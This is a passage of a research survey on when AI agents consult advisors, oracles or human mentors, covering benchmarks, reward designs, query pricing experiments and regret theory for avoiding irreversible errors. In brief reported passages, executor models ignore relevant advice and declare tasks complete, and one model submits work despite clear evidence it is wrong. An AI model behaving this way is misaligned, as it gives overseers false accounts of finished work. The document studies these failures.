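Consulting the advisor before delivery can also lead to an extra round of revision that the agent would not otherwise make. Sowietzki and colleagues did not test an executor that revises its work without advice, so some of the gain credited to the advisor may come from the second attempt. The costs on SWE-bench are consistent with this, since ARIA spent 27 per cent more than the random rule but made only 10 per cent more calls.

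Timing also matters when the stronger model takes over permanently. *LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) let a small model operate a desktop computer until the model's internal activations were more like those from its past failures than its past successes, then gave control to Claude Opus 5. With four small models, this solved 6.55 to 11.94 percentage points more of the tasks than handing over the same share at random.

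In a separate test on 274 household tasks, Lei and Huang's agent solved 159 with learned handover timing and 137 with a handover at a fixed step, at similar cost. But the timing did not have to be exact. When they let the stronger model continue from different steps of failed runs, steps near the recommended ones could work just as well.

### Raising the price

Sowietzki and colleagues also tried λ at 0.35 and 0.50 on SWE-bench. They did not train ARIA again. They took the runs collected at 0.10, recalculated every credit with the higher price, rebuilt the table and tested the new policy on fresh attempts. The last two columns below combine the reported success rates and calls into the net return, which is success minus the total price of the calls:

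| λ | Price per call | Calls per task | Success | Cost | Net return of the rebuilt policy | Net return of the original policy at this price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.029 | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.103 | 2.03 | 34.0% | $18.78 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.147 | 1.55 | 29.3% | $16.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

A higher penalty per call reduced the number of calls, but the agent chose the remaining calls poorly. An agent that never asks has a net return of 0.18 whatever the penalty. At a penalty of 0.35, the rebuilt policy did worse than both the original policy and never asking. At 0.50, never asking was far better than either policy.

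This is probably because Monte Carlo credits depend on what the agent did later in the same run. The agent asked often during training, so some of its decisions not to ask received credit for successes that a later call produced. A policy rebuilt for a higher price per call still doesn't ask at those points, and then skips the later call too. Retraining at the new price would correct this, because the credits would come from runs with fewer calls. The offline method of Min and colleagues avoids the problem by recomputing all later choices for each price.

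The choice of training tasks may also have contributed. Before training, Sowietzki and colleagues ran both models on 100 candidate tasks and kept the 52 that at least one model solved. They did not filter the test set this way, so advice probably led to success less often there than the table predicted.

### Where the controller asks

On SWE-bench, 53.5 per cent of ARIA's calls came just before delivery. There were about 1.5 such calls per task, presumably because a revised solution reaches the delivery point again. Sowietzki and colleagues trained three separate tables for each benchmark. Under all three SWE-bench tables, the agent does not consult the advisor at the first decision point but does so before delivering work that ran cleanly.

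On τ²-bench, 82 per cent of calls came in the "reason" stage, which runs from the fourth decision point until delivery. This is weak evidence about timing, because about 77 per cent of calls would fall in that stage if they were spread evenly over a task's roughly 18 decision points.

The random choices during training allow a more direct check. Sowietzki and colleagues compared asking with not asking in the same state, and weighted each decision by the inverse of its probability so that rare choices were not underrepresented. On SWE-bench, a first call to the advisor before delivering clean work raised the chance of success by an estimated 54 percentage points (95 per cent interval 15 to 85). When the agent already had advice, asking again raised it by an estimated 24 points (interval 4 to 45).

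One mid-task state shows why the final outcome is a better guide than the next step. When an error appeared after earlier advice, asking again lowered the chance of an error-free next step by 35 percentage points. Yet it raised the estimated chance of final success by 23 points, though the interval runs from −3 to 46. A controller rewarded for error-free steps would learn not to ask there, whereas all three of ARIA's SWE-bench tables prescribe asking in the "reason" stage.

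When the orchestrator itself decided whether to call the advisor, it rarely did, averaging 0.41 calls per task on SWE-bench, 0.61 on Terminal-Bench and 0.48 on τ²-bench. Most of these calls came in the last third of the run (77, 64 and 76 per cent, respectively), compared with 47, 25 and 7 per cent of ARIA's calls.

Anthropic's developer documentation, *Advisor tool*, similarly reports that executors tend to ask for advice too rarely on coding tasks unless their instructions specify when to ask. A reminder before the second turn raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points. But on tasks where the executor normally first asked at the seventh turn or later, the success rate fell by 3 to 4 points with the same reminder. A call that early gives the advisor little to read and can replace a better call later.

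The best rule also depends on the type of task. Instructions that made Haiku consult the advisor before changing any file raised its coding success by about 7.5 points, but similar instructions lowered its accuracy on web searches by about 4 points. This supports learning a separate query policy for each type of task, as ARIA does.

Anthropic advises developers that the executor's first call to the advisor usually helps most, when it is made before the executor settles on an approach. ARIA's results on SWE-bench suggest otherwise, since an agent that asked only at the first decision point solved just 24 per cent of tasks. The two are not directly comparable, because that agent asked before anything had run, while Anthropic recommends that the executor look at the relevant files first.

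With newer models, the strategy can work with very few calls. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports that Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor came within 10 per cent of Fable 5's score on the coding test SWE-bench Pro, at 63 per cent of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* adds that Sonnet called the advisor about once per task. Neither source gives Sonnet 5's score without an advisor, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the advice.

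### Advice that the executor ignores

Asking at the right time does not help if the executor ignores the advice. Sowietzki and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro assign each failed run a main cause from a list of 14. When the executor worked on SWE-bench without an advisor, 86 per cent of its failures were due to poor checking, such as submitting a wrong fix without testing it properly. Under ARIA, that share fell to 34 per cent, and ignored advice became the most common cause, at 58 per cent. In these runs, the executor received relevant advice but did not act on it, and often declared the task complete.

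The percentages imply that failures from ignored advice also increased in absolute terms, to about 44 in ARIA's 150 attempts from about 16 under random timing. Part of this increase may come from how the judge labels failures. It can label a wrong fix as a failure of checking if the executor consulted no one, but as ignored advice if the advisor had just warned about the same mistake. ARIA asks most often just before delivery, so many more of its wrong fixes follow such a warning.

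The labels are fairly reliable, although the judge is the same model as the advisor. A human check matched the judge's labels on 35 of 40 failed runs, including 7 of the 10 from ARIA. But even when a label is correct, following the advice might not have solved the task. If following the advice had worked in all 44 cases, ARIA would have solved 77 per cent of the tasks, far more than the advisor's own 62 per cent.

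ARIA penalizes a call to the advisor equally whether the executor uses the advice or ignores it. Its state records that the agent has asked before, but not whether the executor followed the answer, so ARIA cannot stop asking when the executor ignores the advice. It can only learn that calls in some states help less on average. An extra bit in the state could record whether the executor acted on the last advice. Training the executor to use advice would address the cause, but ARIA leaves both models unchanged.

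Anthropic tries to address the problem with suggested instructions that tell the executor to give advice "serious weight" and to depart from it only if a step fails or direct evidence contradicts it. If the executor's own findings conflict with the advice, it should call the advisor again and describe the conflict. This second call costs money under ARIA's price, but it could keep the first from being wasted.

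### How much the tables can tell apart

ARIA learned from 50 to 52 tasks on SWE-bench, 27 on Terminal-Bench and 20 on τ²-bench, repeated to make about 150 to 160 runs for each table. For SWE-bench, this gave nearly 800 usable decisions per table. Each entry would have about 23 decisions if they were spread evenly over the 17 states that can occur and the two choices in each. If about half of the runs succeed, the difference between the average outcomes of two entries has a standard error of about 0.15, five times the penalty for a query. This is small enough to detect the large benefit of asking before delivery, but too large to determine whether an ordinary call raises the success rate by 3 points.

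The three tables for each benchmark differ about as much as this would suggest. All three have the same choice in 10 of 17 states on SWE-bench and in 6 of 17 on Terminal-Bench, while coin tosses would agree in about 4. The Terminal-Bench tables may therefore contain little beyond the choice to ask again before delivery, which all three share. That could also explain their tie with the fixed rule.

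The same noise makes the comparison with the fixed rule on SWE-bench uncertain. ARIA's lead of 6.7 points is 10 attempts out of 150, little more than one standard error if the attempts were independent. The fixed rule needs no training, whereas training one SWE-bench table took about 150 runs. If each run cost as much as one of ARIA's test runs, the total would be about $66, and running both models on the 100 candidate tasks would add about $115.

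All the results come from one pair of models, which newer models have since overtaken. On its own, the executor solved only 18 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, so the advisor had a lot of room to help. According to Anthropic's documentation, an advisor helps less as the executor's ability approaches its own. A new pair would need its own training runs, because ARIA's values depend on how often this executor fails in each state and how often it follows this advisor's advice.

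## Training language models to ask and testing how they respond to prices

ARIA uses a separate controller to decide whether to ask and leaves the language models unchanged. The alternative is to train the model that does the task to make this decision. It can then use everything it has read so far, instead of the controller's 24 states. The model usually also writes its own questions, so it can also fail by asking a vague question and getting a useless answer.

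### Tasks with missing information

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built 300 tasks that an agent can complete only by asking for missing information. Half are software tasks, and half require an SQL database query. Annotators took fully specified tasks from two existing benchmarks and created three to five gaps in each by removing a fact, making a request ambiguous or adding a contradiction. In one database task, for example, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if reference models almost always failed without asking and at least one model usually succeeded when given all the missing facts.

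The agent asks questions through a tool, and a language model with a list of the gaps plays the human. If a question targets a gap, the tool returns the missing fact. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A question that covers several gaps gets the answer to only one, so the agent can't save questions by bundling them. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026), which trains coding models under a query budget, also prevents this by counting every separate question in a message.

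Most gaps become visible only after the agent has started work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11 per cent when it had only the task description. The table shows how four models did in spring 2026. Success means solving the task in at least one of three attempts, and Ask-F1 is a score for the quality of the questions:

| | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 | Software, all facts given | Software, must ask | Ask-F1 |
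|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models asked too few questions. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Claude asked more, but it sometimes submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong. It did this in 8 of the 20 database failures that a judge model classed as pursuing the wrong goal or inventing facts.

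The low success rates make the models look worse at asking than they are, because missing one gap fails the whole task. An agent that finds each of four gaps 61 per cent of the time, independently, finds all four in only 14 per cent of attempts. Given three attempts, it finds all four at least once 36 per cent of the time, close to Claude's 39 per cent on the database tasks.

Newer models score far higher. In early December 2026, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.33, apparently for success in three attempts over both kinds of task. Changes in the testing may explain part of the rise, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33 on the leaderboard, compared with 24 in the paper.

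### What Ask-F1 rewards

Ask-F1 combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve. The score is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions in a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 per cent, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5 per cent. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44 per cent.

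If every useful question resolves a different gap, Ask-F1 simplifies to 2h/(n + k), where h is the number of gaps resolved, n the number of questions and k the number of gaps. One more question then raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new gap is above h/(n + k), which is half the current score. Ask-F1 therefore includes a query price that rises with the agent's score. An agent that has resolved four of five gaps with five questions should ask again only if the chance is above 40 per cent. If it has used 50 questions to resolve the same four gaps, a chance of 8 per cent is enough.

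This price does not depend on how much an answer would help with the task. The agent that has resolved four of five gaps will certainly fail if it stops, but asking another question lowers its expected Ask-F1 unless that question is fairly likely to succeed. The software results show the same mismatch. Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest success rate, because it asked the most questions and needless ones do not affect success.

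### A reward for each question

Trinh and colleagues wanted to train a model to ask better, but considered Ask-F1 too sparse to use as the reward. It arrives once, at the end of the attempt, is zero unless at least one question finds a gap, and doesn't show which questions helped. Rewarding only completed tasks would be worse, because a model that finds each of four gaps 10 per cent of the time finds at least one gap in 34 per cent of attempts, but all four in only one attempt in 10,000.

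They therefore paid the model for each question. A question that resolves a new gap earns 0.3, and an irrelevant or repeated one loses 0.1. At the end, the model also receives the share of gaps it has resolved. In a task with five gaps, this compares with Ask-F1 as follows:

| Questions asked | Gaps resolved | Ask-F1 | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 57% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 1.9 |
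| 20 | 5 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 50 | 4 | 14.5% | −2.6 |

Only the agent that asks 20 questions can complete the task, but it earns about half as much as the one that asks five and misses a gap. The training reward still favours persistence more than Ask-F1 does. With five gaps, a new success adds 0.5 in total and a failure subtracts 0.1, so another question is worth asking whenever its chance of success is above one in six, however many the agent has already asked.

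The agent gets no reward for solving the task. The reward is also not potential-based shaping, so it can change which policy is best. This does little harm in HiL-Bench, where the agent can get the missing facts only by asking. In ordinary work, the same reward would give an agent 0.3 for asking a colleague something it could have looked up.

The paper sets the final reward to zero unless the model has resolved at least one gap, and describes this condition as a safeguard against models that never ask. The condition has no effect, because the reward is based on the share of gaps resolved, which is already zero for those models. A model could still learn not to ask early in training, before it learns to ask well, because asking lowers its reward when less than about 15 per cent of its questions succeed.

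*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes another per-question reward, which measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed model gives to the right answer. This reward gives no signal if the model never asks, so the method adds a separate bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. Both rewards require labelled training tasks. HiL-Bench needs a complete list of gaps, and the information-based method needs the right answer and a label for each ambiguous request.

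### Transfer between database and software tasks

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new tasks of each kind. A chart in Scale AI's edition of the paper, *HiL Bench*, gives these scores, in which the figures for training on the other kind of task are the most likely reading of its labels:

| | Before training | Trained on the other kind | Trained on the same kind |
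|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-F1, database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Ask-F1, software | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Success, database | 11% | | 24% |
| Success, software | 1% | | 7% |

Training on the other kind of task gave a little under half of the improvement in Ask-F1. In Scale AI's announcement of *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than patterns specific to one domain. The transfer is evidence of some general skill, and precision improved along with recall, so the model did not merely ask more often. But every training task had at least three gaps, so the model may have learned partly that something is always missing, or how to phrase a question that this tool accepts. Testing the model on tasks with nothing missing would show whether it had also learned when not to ask.

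The improvement in completed tasks is less certain because there were only 30 tasks. A rise from 11 to 24 per cent is about four tasks, and from 1 to 7 per cent is about two. One per cent of 30 is less than one task, so the scores probably average several rounds of testing.

### An expert that disappears during training

HiL-Bench's model can still consult its oracle after training, but *EAPO* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses an oracle only during training, to help a model learn to reason alone. Reinforcement learning for language models usually compares several attempts at the same problem and makes the better ones more likely. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, an expert's hint can help the model produce a better one.

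The learner, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, can consult up to three copies of QwQ-32B at once as experts. It can send them the whole problem or parts of it, and must combine their answers, which may be wrong. Training uses about 17,000 mathematics problems.

The reward is the final answer's overlap with the correct one, or 0.1 if there is no overlap but the format is right, or 0 otherwise. When the answer is a single number, the reward is in effect 1 for a right answer. Song and colleagues mention a penalty for consulting the experts, but the reward they define doesn't include one.

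Song and colleagues also reduce the learner's reliance on the experts by making replies rarer. At training step s, each reply reaches the learner with probability 1/s, which falls from 100 per cent at the first step to 1 per cent at the hundredth. They gradually shorten the conversation too. The learner consults often at first and much less later, while its accuracy holds steady. They take this as a sign that it has absorbed what the experts taught it. That may be true, but the learner also has less reason to ask as replies become rarer, so the drop in consultations doesn't show that it knows when it needs help.

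The final test, in which the learner has no experts, provides better evidence. Over three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem, the learner answered 64.1 per cent correctly on average, compared with 59.2 per cent for the same model after reinforcement learning without experts and 42.5 per cent before any of this training. QwQ-32B itself scored 70.2 per cent. The average gain over reinforcement learning without experts was 4.9 points, with a gain of 9.0 points on one set and 2.9 points on each of the other two. A second learner, Qwen3-8B, gained 4.5 points, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

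Song and colleagues also compared four schedules for withdrawing the experts. They matched the constant 2 per cent schedule to the total help under their own, which implies a training run of about 320 steps. The third column estimates the total help from that length, assuming the learner asks at a steady rate:

| Chance of a reply at step s | Average score | Total help, in steps with every reply delivered |
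|---|---|---|
| 1/s | 64.1% | 6.3 |
| 1/√s | 62.8% | 34 |
| 1/s² | 59.8% | 1.6 |
| Always 2% | 59.7% | 6.3 |

The same amount of help raised the score by 4.9 points when most of it came early and by only 0.5 when it was spread evenly. Under the best schedule, half of the help arrives in about the first 13 steps, much as in early advising. Five times as much help did no better, although a difference of one point could easily be chance. Song and colleagues report the variance between problems, which doesn't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

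The learner also needs experts with knowledge it lacks. When the experts were copies of itself, it scored 58.9 per cent, no better than when it learned alone.

### Buying information under a budget

Kim, Li and Lee (2026), in *Learning to Ask*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to keep consulting a large one after training. The small model does the reasoning and may send the large model one query per problem, which is all the large model sees. Kim and colleagues measure the price in tokens, counting each reply token as six query tokens, in line with common commercial prices.

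Without training, small models often asked the large model for help more on easy problems than on hard ones, and in many cases asking made their answers less accurate. Many queries left out essential information. For example, a model working on a shopping problem asked for the price of "the pen" without passing on the problem, which was the only place that price was given.

Kim and colleagues considered training everything at once with a Lagrange multiplier for the budget, but expected this to be unstable. The value of asking depends on how good the query is, and a model can't learn to write good queries until it asks in useful places. They split the training into three stages:

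1. The small model learns whether to ask. It first attempts each problem 16 times alone. If it succeeds at most 12 times, it earns a reward of 1 for asking on that problem. Otherwise it earns the reward for not asking.
2. A second small model learns to write the query. It earns a reward only if the query makes sense on its own, the reply stays within a token limit, and the final answer is correct.
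3. The first model learns to use the replies. Text after the query earns a reward for a correct answer. Text before it still earns the reward from stage 1, plus only 0.2 for a correct answer.

The small weight in the last stage keeps the model selective about when it asks. A full reward for correct answers, with no penalty for asking, would push it to ask about everything, like the Q-learner in Lunar Lander.

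After the first stage, the model asked for help on about 20 per cent of the problems in MATH-500 and 85 per cent of those in the harder AIME. The last stage cut its queries by 35 to 40 per cent on easy mathematics problems, but by only about 3 per cent on the hardest. In coding, it usually asked after writing a candidate solution, much as ARIA consults its advisor before delivery, although neither model was rewarded for asking at that point.

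In one coding test, the trained pair solved 34.8 per cent of problems, compared with 10.0 per cent for the small model alone and 40.4 per cent for the large one. The pair's use of the large model cost 16 per cent as much as using that model for everything. About four fifths of the problems contained planted passwords, which made them harder in an unusual way. On the rest, the pair solved 42 per cent, the small model 28 per cent and the large one 52 per cent.

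The advantage over other methods was clearest when Kim and colleagues based the price on the number of tokens, because the queries are short. When they set the same price for every call, several methods that hand over whole problems did as well or better.

The cut-off of 12 successes out of 16 works like a query price that the designer sets by hand. It depends on how often the small model fails, not on how much the large model would help, so the small model learns to ask even about problems that neither can solve. If the price changed, the designer would have to choose a new cut-off and retrain the model. Kim and colleagues likewise trained a separate query writer for each of six token limits.

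### Paying for help at a guaranteed loss

A simpler approach would be to tell a model the price of help and let it decide. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works. The study gave seven open models 2,291 four-option multiple-choice questions. A model could answer for itself or pay to use an expert's answer. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, whichever source it came from.

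The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60, 80 or 95 per cent), a fixed fee (0, 0.1 or 0.2 points) and a waiting cost (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.45, 0.8 or 1.5 points). Each model received every question under all 54 combinations. The models were five Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma-4-E4B and SmolLM3-3B, all with their reasoning mode off. You et al. separately measured each model's confidence in its own answers and adjusted it to match how often the model was right.

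To maximise its expected score, a model should ask when

confidence < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting cost

Suppose a model is 60 per cent confident in its answer, the expert is right 80 per cent of the time and there is no fee. At a waiting cost of 0.1, asking is worth 0.7 points on average and answering is worth 0.6, so the model should ask. At 0.45, asking is worth only 0.35, so the model should answer. At 1.5, the model should answer however unsure it is and however accurate it believes the expert to be, because even a correct expert answer would leave it with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own would leave it with 0.

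The models hardly followed this rule:

| Condition | Asking under the rule | Observed asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost rises from 0 to 0.1 | falls 10.1 to 15.6 points | from a fall of 0.6 to a rise of 14.4 points |
| Expert's accuracy rises from 60% to 95%, no costs | rises 42.0 to 72.4 points | from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 5.6 points |
| Waiting cost of 0.8 | 0% | 20.3% to 96.2% |
| Waiting cost of 1.5 | 0% | 20.8% to 94.1% |

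At the highest price, every model still asked on at least a fifth of trials, and one asked on 94 per cent. Six of the seven asked more often at that price than when waiting was free. The models did not ask much more when the expert was better, so a preference for correct answers over points cannot alone explain their behaviour.

All seven models asked more often on questions where they were less confident. They appear to ask as a way to express doubt, with little regard to the price or to who will answer. Just mentioning that the expert replies after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, made five models ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points.

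The models identified the cost correctly at least 97 per cent of the time and almost always picked the larger of two numbers. But when they had to work out the better choice from the accuracies and the cost, they were right only 59 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for always making the same choice. When they were given both expected scores, they were right 83 to 99.7 per cent of the time. However, in a test on science questions, adding a table of expected scores to the prompt lowered the accuracy of three models' own answers by 6 to 36 points.

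An important limit is that the models' reasoning mode was switched off. You et al. took each decision from the probabilities of the reply's first token, so the models had to do the arithmetic without writing anything down. A wider test covered 46 models, some of them commercial. At the highest waiting cost, 28 clearly asked more than 5 per cent of the time, and 16 of those asked more than half the time. The other 18 did not clearly exceed 5 per cent, so it is common but not universal for models to ask when asking guarantees a loss.

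*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) found the same insensitivity to cost in a different task, in which models decide whether a robot should act or ask a question. The stated cost of a question rose from 1 to 10, and asking stopped being worthwhile at about 5.3, but no model's rate of asking followed the cost. One model asked in every episode at every cost, while another's rate of asking ranged from 11 to 89 per cent depending on how the prompt explained the choice.

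### Stated prices and learned prices

These experiments show that writing a query price in the prompt isn't enough to make an ordinary language model act on it. HiL-Bench's early results don't conflict with this. Models there asked too little, but in both cases how often the models asked had little to do with what an answer was worth.

The results are much weaker evidence about learned query policies. For a Q-learner or ARIA, the designer subtracts the price from the reward, so neither has to read it. Whether a language model can interpret "1.5 points" in a prompt is therefore irrelevant to them. The multiple-choice task also ends after one decision, so it can't test whether a model would ask early for a benefit that comes late.

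You et al. trained three of the models on stated prices, using three methods. On new questions with prices in the same range, the average loss from wrong choices fell by 59 to 87 per cent. It was at least 0.100 points per question before training and at most 0.041 after. When waiting costs were higher than in training, the loss fell further in two models but grew in SmolLM3-3B.

Training also made the models less consistent. You and colleagues built sets of three conditions in which asking had the same expected score, for example because a better expert charged a higher fee. Before training, the models' choices differed within 5 to 10 per cent of these sets, and afterwards within 11 to 31 per cent. This is partly because the models had begun to respond to prices, since a model that ignores them makes the same choice throughout a set. But it also means that the trained models were sometimes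 reacting to individual numbers instead of adding them up.

One of the three methods was imitation, in which the model copies the choice the rule prescribes. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) argues that decisions learned by imitation don't change with the price of a question, because imitation treats a needless question and a wrong answer as equally bad. That applies when all the examples share one price. You and colleagues varied the price from example to example and stated it each time, so the model could learn how the choice depends on it.

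In a further test on trivia questions, You and colleagues reused the answers from eight models and the expert, but let the rule decide when to ask instead of the models. This also worked, gaining 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. A simpler version used only each model's average accuracy, so it made the same choice for every question at a given price, and it gained just as much. The benefit therefore came from taking the price into account, and judging individual questions added nothing.

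None of this work tests a language model that learns from delayed rewards at several prices. Such a test would need a task with many steps and a reward given only at the end, minus the total price of the questions asked. The price per question would change between attempts and appear in the prompt. If the model had learned what answers are worth, it would ask less as the price rose and stop once asking guaranteed a loss, even at prices not used in training.

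## Guarantees for agents that can ask a mentor

While the experiments so far tested particular agents on particular tasks, a smaller body of theory gives guarantees that hold for every task meeting stated conditions. These guarantees are usually stated in terms of regret, the total reward of a reference policy minus the agent's total reward over the same number of steps. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average regret per step tends to zero.

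The number of queries can also grow sublinearly. If it grows as the square root of T, an agent needs on the order of 100 queries in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. The share of steps with a query therefore falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and it tends to zero as T grows. Such bounds describe growth and usually leave out constant factors, so they don't predict the exact number of queries for any one task.

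### Traps and a safe adviser

Most regret bounds assume that an agent can recover from any mistake, because the task restarts or because every state stays within reach. In the lock, for example, a wrong first choice ruins only one episode. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes a task where one mistake is permanent. An agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it enters a trap, a state it can't leave, and earns 0 forever. In a second task, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which task it faces has to guess, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both.

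Random exploration makes this worse. Kosoy notes that methods such as epsilon-greedy Q-learning eventually enter every trap they encounter. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.05, an agent that already knows the safe action still takes the other one, which leads into the trap, on 2.5 per cent of steps. Its chance of avoiding the trap for 200 steps is 0.6 per cent.

An oracle can tell the agent which action is safe, so the agent doesn't have to try the unsafe one to find out. In Kosoy's version, which builds on Clouse's "ask for help", the agent can delegate a step to an adviser and watch what the adviser does. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses about how the task works and how the adviser behaves. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking an optimal action.

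The agent repeatedly samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and plans as if it were true. It takes the planned action only if the adviser would sometimes do so under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible. Otherwise it delegates. Each delegation reveals at least a minimum amount of information on average, and the agent's initial uncertainty is at most ln N, so the number of delegations is limited. Shihab and colleagues bound the number of queries in the same way, dividing a starting quantity by the least that each query removes.

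Kosoy measures time by the horizon h = 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter at discount γ. Regret grows at most as h^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as h^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000, these powers are 1,000 and 10. The regret bound also grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, the bound is smaller than the largest possible loss only for horizons above about a trillion steps, even if every other factor is 1.

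### Avoiding a catastrophe by asking

An agent in the real world rarely meets exactly the same state twice, and nobody can list every hypothesis about the world. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) relies on similarity between states instead. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable error. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs.

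A low average risk isn't enough for this, because an agent that runs a 0.1 per cent risk at every step has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to tend to zero as the planned length of the run, T, increases. The agent knows T and is more careful in longer runs.

The oracle is a mentor with a fixed policy. If the agent asks, it learns the mentor's action for the current state and takes it. It receives no other feedback, not even its payoffs. Regret is measured against the mentor, who may not be optimal, so the guarantee is useless if the mentor is reckless.

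The main assumption, local generalization, is that the mentor's action in one state is almost as safe in a similar state. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in state x, and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. For any other state x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is a constant L times the distance between the states. If L is 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, copying the mentor's action from x′ changes the risk by at most 0.002.

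Even with a perfectly safe mentor, this assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the regret of any algorithm with sublinear queries tends to 1, so catastrophe becomes almost certain. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and divide that range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent predict which is safe in another. If L is 1, the risky action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that makes 1,000 queries in a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000.

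The agent therefore also needs to know a set of candidate policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. A finite VC dimension is sufficient if the states are spread out, so that no small region is too likely. The VC dimension is the largest number of states to which the candidates can assign two actions in every possible combination. For example, rules of the form "brake if the car ahead is closer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1. If an adversary can choose the states freely, the candidates must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that limits how many mistakes the adversary can force.

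The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of candidates that would have acted differently from the mentor. At other steps, it draws a candidate according to the weights. If the mentor has already named the candidate's proposed action in a state within a set distance of the current one, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it asks. Unlike value-of-information methods, this rule doesn't estimate the value of an answer. It is closer to the advice-novelty rule, which also compares the current state only with states where the learner has asked, but it additionally requires the mentor to have named the same action.

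If a single number describes the state, regret falls at least as fast as T^(−1/3) and the number of queries grows no faster than T^(5/6), ignoring logarithmic factors.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent can survive and still do the task badly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* extends the result to Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent's actions influence its later states. The mentor and the agent start from the same state and run separately for T steps, and regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's. If the mentor reaches a good state and the agent falls into a trap, the agent's regret includes all the reward it misses from then on.

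The theorem keeps the assumptions about candidate policies and applies local generalization to the task's dynamics: copying the mentor's action from a similar state must lead to similar probabilities for the next state. Under these assumptions, if n numbers describe the state, regret and queries both grow at most as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

apart from logarithmic and constant factors. Both are therefore sublinear, even with infinitely many states and irreversible errors.

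The proof has three steps. The first shows that an algorithm that would learn well if it saw the mentor's action at every step still learns well from random queries. This limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. The next step adds the familiarity rule, which limits the damage from each departure. Multiplying the two limits gives the total extra risk. The table shows the quantities for states between 0 and 1, with L and all other constants set to 1 and logarithms left out:

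| | 10,000 steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Queries in unfamiliar states | 100 | 10,000 |
| Departures from the mentor's policy | 10 | 100 |
| Extra risk per departure | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Total extra risk | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Reward lost | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last step of the proof converts risk into lost reward. It splits regret into losses from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and losses from being in worse states. Each departure from the mentor's action loses at most 1 immediately, so worse actions lose about 10 in the shorter run. Worse states can lose up to 1 at every later step, so the proof multiplies the total extra risk by T, which gives 1,000. Because of this multiplication, the total risk has to shrink, not just the average.

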